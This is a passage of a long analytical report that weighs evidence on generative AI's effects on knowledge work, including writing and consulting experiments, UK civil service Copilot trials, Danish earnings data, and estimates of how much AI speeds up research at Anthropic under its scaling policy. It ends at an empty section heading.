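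Checking facts also takes time. Suppose a press release contains five facts and each takes two minutes to verify. A writer who already knows the facts doesn't need to check their own draft but does need to check ChatGPT's, which uses up ten of the eleven minutes saved. For this reason, Noy and Zhang expected the time savings in real jobs to be somewhat lower than in their experiment, though still often worthwhile.

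Saving time on one document also doesn't necessarily lead to more work getting done. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025) studied 66 firms where randomly chosen staff received Microsoft 365 Copilot. Those staff spent less time on email, but the study detected no change in the quantity or mix of their tasks.

### Finding, summarising and inventing

Mathias Klier and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of office work with 128 knowledge workers at an industrial company. The University of Ulm ran the experiment with the German manufacturer Liebherr and describes it in *GenAI in knowledge work*. Some employees had a generative AI application, and a control group did the same tasks without it. Both groups researched information (acquiring knowledge), summarised content (packaging it) and developed new ideas (creating it).

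Klier and colleagues found that the employees with AI were faster on all three tasks. Their summaries and ideas were better than the control group's, but their research results were worse. An employer who measured only time would have counted the research task as a success too.

The university gives no figures on its project page and says only that the effect on quality depended on the kind of task. With 64 people in each group, a difference in a simple comparison has to be at least about a third of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. The trial could therefore establish only effects that were at least moderate, and it could easily have missed smaller ones.

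The split may arise because AI can write a good summary or list of ideas without relying on facts from its memory. The employee has the source text for the summary, and an idea has no single right answer. Research does depend on facts, and a wrong one can look the same as a right one. But AI can help people find some kinds of information. In a randomised trial, *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), people who had to get information out of complex documents did 17% better and were 34% faster with AI. On a data analysis task, people with AI did 12% worse and were no faster. "Research" is therefore too broad a category to predict whether AI will help, and a manager would have to test AI on the particular kind of research that staff do.

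Klier and colleagues also found that the gap between strong and weak performers narrowed on some tasks and widened on another. *The Value of GenAI in Knowledge Work*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which took part in the project, reports that people who initially performed worse gained the most and that the gap closed only partially.

A simple model explains how the same tool can do both. Suppose a finished text is a blend of the AI's draft and the writer's own ability, so that

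grade = *a* × *D* + (1 − *a*) × *S*

where *D* is the grade the AI's draft would get, *S* is the grade the writer would get alone, and *a* is how much the writer relies on the draft. Take two invented writers who would score 3 and 6 alone. If the draft is worth 5.5 and both rely on it heavily (*a* = 0.8), they score 5.0 and 5.6. The weaker writer gains 2 points, the stronger one loses 0.4, and the gap shrinks from 3 points to 0.6. Noy and Zhang found a similar narrowing, except that their stronger writers kept their grades.

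Now suppose the AI's draft is full of errors and worth only 2. The stronger worker notices, discards it and still scores 6. The weaker worker doesn't notice and scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. The gap grows to 3.8 points, and the average falls from 4.5 to 4.1. So the spread would widen where the AI is often wrong and people differ in how well they can tell. Klier's trial may not have worked exactly this way, but other evidence suggests that skill in using AI can matter a lot. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or traditional resources, and found that the gains depended on how skilled people were at using the AI.

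### Consultants and a case that GPT-4 got wrong

The clearest demonstration of overreliance in this kind of work comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, a year before the trial of consultants doing data science there. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and short training in writing prompts. The final paper came out this year, but the consultants used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023, which is now more than three and a half years old.

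About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 steps that ran from brainstorming to a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 handled these steps well. The other half used a spreadsheet and interviews with staff to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers chose this case because GPT-4 got it wrong when given the instructions and the materials.

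| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality of answers (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last step | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe task, quality was about 32% higher with AI. The 2023 working paper reported an increase of more than 40%, and *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) still cites that figure.

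On the brand case, consultants with AI were right 19 percentage points less often than those without it, although they had all the information they needed and were free to ignore GPT-4. The paper's abstract gives this as "19% less likely", but relative to the control group's 84% it is a fall of about 23%. The AI must therefore have misled at least about 23% of the consultants who would have been right on their own, and more if it also corrected some who would have been wrong.

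They did save about nine minutes each on average. By Lijo's ratio, AI is worth using on this case only if a wrong strategic recommendation does less harm than losing about 48 minutes, which is hard to believe for any client.

Consultants trained in prompting did slightly better on the shoe task than those who had GPT-4 without the training. They were right about the brand less often, though that difference is only borderline significant. The training may have made people more willing to use the tool without helping them recognise when it was wrong. The trained group also finished sooner.

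The brand case was the only one of its kind in the experiment and, like the planted errors in the search trials, it doesn't show how often people would meet such a problem at work. The setting strongly encouraged consultants to use the tool, and nearly everyone given it did. Consultants left to themselves might have relied on it less. A current model would very probably interpret the interviews correctly and get the case right. The trial does show how skilled people with a financial reason to do well respond to a well-written wrong answer, and the shoppers and patients in the trials of search and health advice responded in much the same way.

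### The MIT essay study

Timing and grading a text also do not measure what the writer learns from writing it. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, became famous for trying to measure this. The 54 participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, while the researchers recorded their brains' electrical activity with scalp sensors (electroencephalography, or EEG).

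*PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, describes a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which the ChatGPT group had the weakest brain connectivity. Connectivity is how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. The group also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of these effects persisted when they later wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

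The study is relevant here because one group used a search engine, the tool that ChatGPT replaced for many students. But the study is too small to support much. Three equal groups would have had 18 people each, and a comparison of that size reliably detects only differences of about one standard deviation. The claim that the effects last is weaker still, because it rests on the final session. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 of the 54 participants were left by then, and those who come back may differ from those who don't.

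In a published comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue that the results "could be interpreted more conservatively". This seems right, particularly for the brain recordings. A person who has ChatGPT write an essay is doing less, so lower brain activity is expected and isn't a measure of harm. The same person would probably also show less activity when using a calculator than when doing long division.

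The findings on memory and ownership are easier to believe because they fit what people did in Noy and Zhang's trial. Someone who pastes in a page and changes a few words won't remember much of it. This hardly matters for a routine email, but it defeats the purpose of a student essay, which is for the student to learn something. The trials of learning with AI give better evidence of this lost learning than the EEG does.

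### Texts that grow alike

When many people write with the same model, their texts may become more alike. Researchers usually measure this by using software to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how close the lists are on average.

Most of the evidence suggests that AI help makes people's work more uniform. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reviews an experiment with 293 writers in which Doshi and Hauser found that stories written with AI ideas were more alike, which they called "creative convergence". The consultants' AI-assisted shoe ideas were better than the control group's but resembled each other more. Klier and colleagues also found signs of more similar results among the industrial company's employees.

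Two experiments compared AI with another tool. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes one in which ChatGPT helped people produce more ideas, and more elaborate ones, than a creativity tool without a language model, but the ideas differed less from person to person. *PAUSE* describes the other, in which novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who used a simple image search or no aid, and often copied elements from the AI's pictures. *Who Thinks First?* notes that the effects on diversity vary across experiments.

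It does no harm if a thousand employees send similar polite replies to customers, but similarity matters when an organisation collects many ideas in order to use the best one. In an invented example, a company asks ten people for one product idea each. Without AI, each idea has an independent 20% chance of being a winner, so the chance of at least one winner is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With AI, each idea has a 30% chance, but the ten people come up with only four distinct ideas between them. The chance of at least one winner falls to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, even though each person's idea is better.

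The University of Ulm's account suggests that writing more targeted prompts and critically reworking the AI's output can reduce the effect. That is probably good advice, but in Noy and Zhang's trial very few people spent more than a few minutes reworking the output.

### What graders can and cannot see

Noy and Zhang's graders gave the ChatGPT group higher marks for originality as well as for writing and content. But a grader who reads one text at a time can't see whether many others say the same thing. Each text may well have been more original than what its writer would have produced alone, while the whole set became less varied.

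Graders also can't spot a wrong fact unless they know the right one. If a press release gives the wrong launch date for a product, a marketer from another company won't notice and may give the text a 6 for its clear, confident style. Noy and Zhang considered requiring accuracy on open-ended research tasks, but judged that checking every claim would have exceeded their grading budget.

More graders would not solve this, because averaging their scores doesn't correct for a gap in knowledge that they all share. Averaging does reduce the effect of individual disagreement. The scores of any two of Noy and Zhang's graders correlated only moderately, at 0.44, but the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives 3 × 0.44 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.44), or about 0.70, for three graders. Differences in taste also largely cancel out over hundreds of texts.

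The consultants' brand case is the best illustration, because the researchers knew the right answer and kept it from the graders, who rated the arguments on clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Correct recommendations written without AI averaged about 6.0 out of 10. Wrong recommendations written with AI scored roughly 6.8 to 7.1, after adjusting for differences between the consultants. A client who judged the advice by how well it was argued would therefore have tended to prefer a wrong answer written with GPT-4 to the right one written without it.

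In such a trial, the size of the quality gain also depends a good deal on whether people or an AI grade the texts. GPT-4 gave the shoe answers written without AI an average of 7.1, while the human graders gave them 4.4. GPT-4 still scored the AI-assisted answers higher, but by 17% to 19%, compared with 30% to 34% for the human graders.

Blind grading is the right way to keep prejudice about AI out of the marks, but it also hides whether the writer used AI, which readers care about. *PAUSE* cites a study in which AI-drafted email replies were more polished and more positive, yet recipients who suspected the sender had used AI trusted the sender less.

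## Microsoft 365 Copilot in the British civil service

Microsoft 365 Copilot adds a chatbot to Word, Outlook, Teams, Excel and PowerPoint. It drafts documents, summarises emails and meetings, and answers questions using files the user has permission to open. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, the British government gave it to 20,000 officials in twelve organisations, including the Home Office, the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions. The officials did work similar to that in the writing trials, but on real emails and briefings, and nobody graded the results.

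The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

### Where the 26 minutes came from

Towards the end of the trial, the Government Digital Service asked participants how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose from bands ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts then averaged the answers, counting each band as its midpoint and the top band as 60 minutes.

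Counting the top band as 60 minutes is cautious, but officials were guessing how much time they saved. Programmers in METR's first trial also guessed, and they mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

The survey drew 7,115 replies, about 36% of the number of licences. The people who replied were keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas usage data showed that about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous month. If everyone who didn't reply had saved no time, the average saving over all 20,000 licences would be about 9 minutes. Most of the people who didn't reply probably saved some time, so an average based on everyone's answers would probably fall between 9 and 26 minutes.

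The trial had no control group or baseline measurements, and nobody measured the amount or quality of the work officials completed. The Government Digital Service acknowledges that the time savings are self-reported and that it could not identify how people spent the time they saved. Its other headline results are claims about adoption, such as that 82% of users would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

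### How Microsoft and ministers used the figure

ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* reports that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the pilot highlighted the significant productivity boosts from AI tools. Horton (2025), in *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot*, reports the result alongside the government's target of £45 billion a year in public sector productivity savings. Chambers, in *Microsoft AI saves UK civil servants two weeks of work per year*, calls it a "major productivity boost".

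Microsoft published a statement in which its UK chief executive said the 26 minutes meant "less time on admin, more time delivering what matters". The second claim goes beyond the evidence, because the trial did not establish what officials did with the time, although many said they spent more of it on strategic work. Microsoft also promoted the results in a webinar with the Government Digital Service, *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*.

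### Diaries and observed tasks

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations, evaluated its own pilot more closely. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences, about 70% of them for volunteers and 30% for a random sample of staff. The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, recording each task they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. It received 300 usable diaries. Volunteers were about twice as likely to return one as staff chosen at random.

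The evaluators adjusted the savings by counting time spent on a task as a loss if the person didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6 hours, and changed generating an image from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour.

The true value lies somewhere between the two figures. If an official makes a chart only because Copilot makes it quick, the unadjusted method counts the time saved over making it by hand, as if the chart were worth all the hours that would have taken, while the adjusted method gives the chart no value.

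After adjustment, Copilot saved the most time on drafting documents, at 1.3 hours. It saved 0.8 hours on summarising research and 0.7 hours on summarising meetings. Scheduling took 0.6 hours longer with Copilot, though people recorded it only 14 times.

Multiplying each adjusted saving by the number of times people recorded that task gives a total of roughly 610 hours, or about two hours per diary. That is about 25 minutes a day, almost the same as the headline figure from the cross-government survey. This suggests that users' estimates were fairly consistent, but both figures rely on estimates by people who chose to reply.

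Usage data make it harder to apply such a saving to every licence holder. Microsoft's dashboard recorded an average of 1.14 Copilot actions per licence holder per working day at the department, so each action would have to save about 23 minutes to save 26 minutes a day. Summarising a long meeting might save that much time, but tidying up an email wouldn't.

The evaluators knew the diaries might be biased, so they also watched 11 officials do short fictional tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Another analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

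| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with and without (out of 5) | Quality with and without (out of 5) | Saving in the diaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 and 2.5 | 4.0 and 3.0 | 48 min |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 and 4.0 | 4.7 and 3.5 | 12 min |
| Making a slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 and 5.0 | 1.0 and 2.0 | None |
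| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 and 2.7 | 1.5 and 2.7 | 36 min |

Copilot users summarised reports much faster and better. Their emails were slightly better but took about as long. They made slides faster, but with so many mistakes that a colleague would have had to redo much of the work. They analysed data more slowly and less accurately.

Each average comes from only two or three people, so one slow reader could account for much of the 29-minute gap in summarising. The sessions contradict the diaries on two of the four tasks, although the evaluators conclude that the two showed similar trends and that bias therefore had little effect on the reported savings. For data analysis, people reported saving more than half an hour, but the observed users were slower with Copilot.

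In the diary study, 22% of respondents said they had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, 43% said they hadn't, and 11% weren't sure. Most of the others didn't answer. These figures don't measure how often Copilot made errors, and someone who missed every error would have answered no. Some interviewees said they might not check Copilot's work thoroughly if they weren't going to share it.

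The department found no robust evidence that the time savings were improving productivity. Six colleagues without licences also said they hadn't seen any improvement. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported in its headline that the trial found "no productivity improvement". That is too strong, because the evaluators say productivity wasn't a key aim and they collected little data on it.

### A comparison group at Work and Pensions

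In January 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions, another participant, published *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*. Researchers surveyed 1,716 licence holders and 2,535 similar colleagues without a licence about the time they spent on eight routine tasks, and estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day.

The 19-minute and 26-minute figures measure different things. The estimated savings for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for finding information and average 19, so the headline is the average saving per task. Adding the eight together would give more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour.

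The estimate also depends on how the researchers adjusted for enthusiasm about AI. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, who were much more interested in AI than the comparison group. The estimated saving was 10 to 12 minutes after adjusting for age, grade, job and similar characteristics, and 19 minutes after also adjusting for interest in AI. The researchers reason that enthusiasts may spend longer on these tasks anyway, so a simple comparison hides part of the benefit. They may be right, but the survey asked people to recall their initial interest after months of using Copilot, and a good experience may have affected their memory. The researchers acknowledge this problem and the lack of random assignment.

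### Licences handed out by lottery

Microsoft had already run a much stronger test with large companies. When it first sold Copilot, firms could buy only a few licences. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes how 56 firms agreed to assign some of them by lottery and keep to the result for at least six months. The researchers, who all work at Microsoft, used data that its software already collects to compare how winners and losers spent their time.

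The sample later grew to 66 firms and 7,137 workers. The table shows results from a 2025 version of Dillon's paper. "Regular users" used Copilot in more than half of the weeks.

| | Before the trial | Change for everyone given a licence | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours a week on email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Email conversations replied to each week | 13.6 | −0.1 (could be chance) | −0.2 (could be chance) |
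| Hours a week in Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (could be chance) | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Word documents completed each week | 0.76 | +0.03 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Hours from start to finish of a shared document | 288 | −42 | −73 |

A saving of 1.3 hours a week on email alone is about 16 minutes per working day, averaged over everyone with a licence. The figure does not rely on anyone's guess, so it is the best evidence that the British officials did save time.

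The size of the saving, however, depends on what counts as time spent on email. In the earlier report, which measured only time spent reading messages, licence holders saved 12 minutes a week. The 1.3-hour figure also includes writing and gaps of up to 15 minutes between messages. People with Copilot dealt with their email in fewer sittings, so some of that saving probably came from having fewer gaps. Some people may also have read summaries in Copilot's chat window, which the measure of time in Outlook would miss.

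The figure for regular Copilot users is less stable because the researchers in effect attribute the whole benefit to them, so a stricter definition of regular use gives a larger saving per person. A revised version of the paper counts the 80% of licence holders who used the tool and finds a saving of two hours a week in the second half of the trial. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* reports that the saving across everyone offered a licence is now 1.4 hours, close to the earlier estimate.

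The results for documents became weaker as the sample grew. The first report found that licence holders finished Word documents 6% faster. In the larger sample, the difference could be due to chance, except for documents that several people worked on, which licence holders finished in about 14% less time. Licence holders spent as long in meetings as everyone else, even though they used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program.

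The researchers' explanation is that people can change how they handle their own inbox but need colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. Few of the licence holders' colleagues had Copilot, so a wider roll-out might have a larger effect. The researchers found no sign of a larger effect among workers with more licensed colleagues, but even in that group only about 37% of close colleagues had a licence.

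The trial can't show whether the emails got better or worse, because the researchers never saw their contents. Most firms also kept their highest-priority staff out of the lottery, since entering it meant a 50% chance of not getting Copilot. The people with the most to gain may therefore be missing from the trial, as they were from METR's second trial.

### Reported savings and Danish pay records

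If Copilot frees up time, that might eventually affect what employers pay for labour. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for such effects from chatbots in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations including office clerks, accountants, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, then used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

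Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than similar non-users, but they had also done so before ChatGPT existed, so the gap is a selection effect. Without earlier records, the gap would have looked like an effect of AI. It didn't change detectably after the launch, and the data rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no detectable change in earnings among people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

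*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the May 2025 version of the study, ruled out effects above 1%, so the newer estimate leaves more room for a real change. The earlier version also put average reported savings at 3% of working time, or about 13 minutes of a 7.4-hour day, half the British figure.

The reported savings may be real despite these null results. An official who finishes a briefing half an hour early still works a full day for the same salary. In Denmark, 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, as did 89% in the Department for Work and Pensions. That could mean more or better public services, which pay records don't measure. Even if half of a 3% time saving had turned into higher pay, pay would have risen by 1.5%, which the study can't rule out.

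The study weakens the claim that time savings quickly become money. It also found that chatbots created new work, which a question about time saved would miss. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, and about a third of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing output or compliance. Some teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work dealing with homework that students had written with one.

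However, chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation since ChatGPT's launch, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's. Too few people moved to raise the average, and people who change jobs often get a pay rise anyway, so this is only a hint of what may come later.

### What the departments did next

The Department for Business and Trade took back licences when its pilot ended, which disappointed many users. The department was still working out whether Copilot was worth the money when it published its evaluation in August 2025, and said further evaluation was needed.

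The Department for Work and Pensions expanded access sooner, giving all staff the free version of Copilot in April 2025, shortly after its trial ended. The free version can't search the department's own files. The evaluation, published nine months later, covered only the paid version, so it provides no direct evidence for the decision. It recommends targeted training and inclusive allocation for paid licences, and concludes that Copilot "can deliver measurable and meaningful benefits".

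The departments could have had a control group without using more licences. Each had a fixed number, so many staff would have gone without Copilot anyway. Departments could have drawn lots among volunteers and let those who missed out have Copilot three months later. The Department for Business and Trade did give about 300 licences to randomly chosen staff. For a controlled trial, it needed only to pick a second random group, leave them without Copilot and measure the same things for both.

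The measurement would also have taken only 200 hours of officials' time, plus marking, if 100 licence holders and 100 people from the control group had each done an hour-long observed task. That test could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, slightly less than the gain in grades that Noy and Zhang found when writers used ChatGPT. If Copilot really saved all 20,000 participants 26 minutes a day, it was saving them nearly 8,700 hours in total every working day.

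There is a good argument that a department doesn't need this much proof to buy software. If a licence costs £20 a month and an official's time costs £25 an hour (both invented prices), the licence pays for itself by saving 48 minutes a month, or a little over two minutes a working day. The purchase would still make sense if the survey figure were ten times too high. If the software turned out badly, the department could cancel the licences, as the Department for Business and Trade did. A trial takes months, and the tool it tests may be out of date by the time the results appear.

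I'd accept this argument for a few thousand licences used mainly for drafting and summaries, where all the evidence points the same way.

The argument is weaker for slides and data analysis. Observed users made more mistakes on these tasks, and a wrong figure in a briefing can cost far more than the licence.

It also doesn't cover decisions that depend on the size of the saving, such as budgets. At the same invented £25 an hour, 26 minutes a day for half a million officials would be worth about £1.2 billion a year, less than 3% of the £45 billion target. Even that assumes everyone saves as much time as the survey respondents, and that departments turn the time into useful work or lower costs. Staff cuts based on the figure would also be harder to reverse than a subscription.

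Reversing a roll-out also gets harder as people come to rely on the tool. Some officials at the Department for Business and Trade, particularly those with disabilities, found it difficult to readjust when they lost Copilot. Once everyone has an AI tool, a department can no longer compare staff who have one with staff who don't. Since April 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions has been able to compare the paid version only with the free one, though that is now the right baseline for a department deciding whether to buy licences.

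## How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

If an AI company underestimates how much AI speeds up its own research, it may have less time than it thinks to make its next models safe. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets out consequences if AI roughly doubles the company's pace of progress.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's threshold for AI speeding up research. To meet it, capabilities must be progressing, or Anthropic must expect them to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

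Anthropic had pledged in the policy to stop training any model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to an unofficial summary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, the February version instead requires the company to publish an "affirmative case" once it crosses the threshold for AI research. The affirmative case identifies the risks from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) and the measures against them. The July version also provides for Risk Reports and external reviews of them.

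In early November 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports.

### Anthropic's output figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code at that time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code*. In an October securities filing, covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, Anthropic put Claude's share above 90%. It also said that its engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

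These claims all describe adoption, not speedup. The 90% is the share of code that Claude wrote. An engineer could have Claude write 90% of their code and still save no time if instructing Claude and checking its work took as long as writing the code by hand.

The multiples measure lines of code, and Anthropic says that eight times the lines is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Longer code isn't necessarily better, and colleagues still have to review it. Other software firms lost much of their gain at that step. The figures are also averages over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few people running many agents could raise them even if the typical engineer's output changed much less.

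The jump from 8 to 45 between one quarter and the next is a reason to doubt that lines of code measure research speed. If they did, Anthropic's research would have become about five times as fast between spring and summer, though the two figures have slightly different baselines.

Anthropic also has an internal test of how much each new model can speed up training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and that by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. The test measures speedups against a clear baseline, but it covers one kind of task, and researchers spend only part of their time on it.

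### What eight times the code implies for research

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR used a simple economic model to estimate how much more research people do when they produce eight times as much code. He was estimating the *researcher uplift*, where an uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast.

The model treats research output *Y* as a combination of code *C* and everything else *O*, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments:

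*Y* = *C*^*β* × *O*^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. Suppose AI multiplies the amount of code by *M* and leaves everything else unchanged. Dividing output after AI by output before it cancels *O*, which leaves

uplift = *M*^*β*

Kwa sets *β* at one half, roughly the middle of the range people consider reasonable when asked. Eight to the power 0.5 is 2.83, so eight times the code makes researchers about 2.8 times as productive. If researchers had spent only a third of their time on code, *β* would be one third and the uplift would be 2.

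The formula also assumes that code and other work can replace each other moderately well. Kwa relaxed this assumption with a more general formula. If its elasticity of substitution is below 1, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, and if it is above 1, code can largely replace that work. The table shows what would have to be true for code output to rise eightfold.

| Elasticity | Speedup in writing code, per hour | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
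|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with the elasticity because researchers shift their time. At an elasticity of 0.5, they soon have all the code they need and spend the hours they save on other work. At 2, code is so useful that they spend most of the day on it, so they can produce eight times as much code with a smaller speedup per hour. Kwa rules out elasticities well below 0.5 because it is hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time on code.

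This stability depends on researchers dividing their time in the way that produces the most research. Suppose the elasticity is 0.25, the value Demirer and colleagues used for software developers, but researchers keep spending half their time on code because they enjoy it. Eight times the code would then raise research output by only about 26%. Kwa acknowledges that coding with AI is often fun and that people may do too much of it. The programmers in METR's first trial kept using AI even though it slowed them down.

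### Wordier code and barely useful code

Kwa's calculation also assumes that a line of code today is worth as much as a line before AI, which probably isn't true. In METR's first trial, ten developers who finished tasks both with and without AI wrote 1.83 times as many lines with it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing 8 by 1.83 to adjust for this leaves about 4.4 times as much code. If AI also speeds up low-stakes code more than the code that matters most, the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

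Kwa doubts that wordier code explains more than about a factor of two of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8.0 times over the next two quarters. Newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones, so most of the later rise must have another cause. However, if researchers stop reading the code, they have less reason to keep it short.

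That other cause could be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples of these "Cadillac Tasks" from METR include a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. AI might speed up such work more than twentyfold, but the result may be only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code, so the gain in speed is larger than the gain in value.

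Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, thinks a doubling of researchers' productivity is plausible, but he also thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, Anthropic has around 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

The calculation could also underestimate the uplift, because it includes only AI's help with code. If AI speeds up the rest of the work by 30%, the uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

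### Adding computing power

Even 2.8 would not mean that Anthropic's research goes 2.8 times as fast. Researchers have to test their ideas by training and running models, and faster coding doesn't give them more computers. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate Kwa borrows, suggests that the speed of research is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by 2.83 and computing power stays the same, research speeds up by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8 times. To double the overall pace, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive. Anthropic could therefore have been right to say in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace of progress, even if its researchers were already more than twice as productive.

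Kwa doesn't find the lower figure reassuring. Anthropic's threshold is for overall progress, so by this estimate the company might not cross it until AI has automated more than 90% of coding.

### Asking the people who use it

In March 2026, Anthropic polled about 130 of its staff, and their median estimate was that AI multiplied their output by four. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, takes this to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if it had no AI but its technical staff worked four times as many hours, and thinks this is very unlikely to be true.

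In a May review, METR (2026) also criticized Anthropic's February Risk Report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR said that the survey gave little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

METR had just run a more careful survey of its own, covering 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026. Besides how much faster they worked, METR asked them how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to match the value of their work, and what fraction of that value they could have produced without AI.

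The median value gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, and the median speed gain was 3 times, so an employer who asked only about speed would have got an answer at least 1.5 times as large. The larger gain in speed fits METR's argument that people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important.

Even the value figures are probably too high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR suspects this is because they knew how badly programmers had misjudged their speed in its first trial. Seven people reported at least two value gains of ten times or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, around when the first trial measured a slowdown, though among different people.

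METR's sample is a weak guide to Anthropic. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and 37% of respondents were academics or PhD students, who have older models and far less computing power than people at AI companies.

METR's analysis of its staff's Claude Code transcripts gives only an upper limit on the speedup, because the transcripts cover tasks that staff chose to give Claude, including some they wouldn't have done by hand.

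### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

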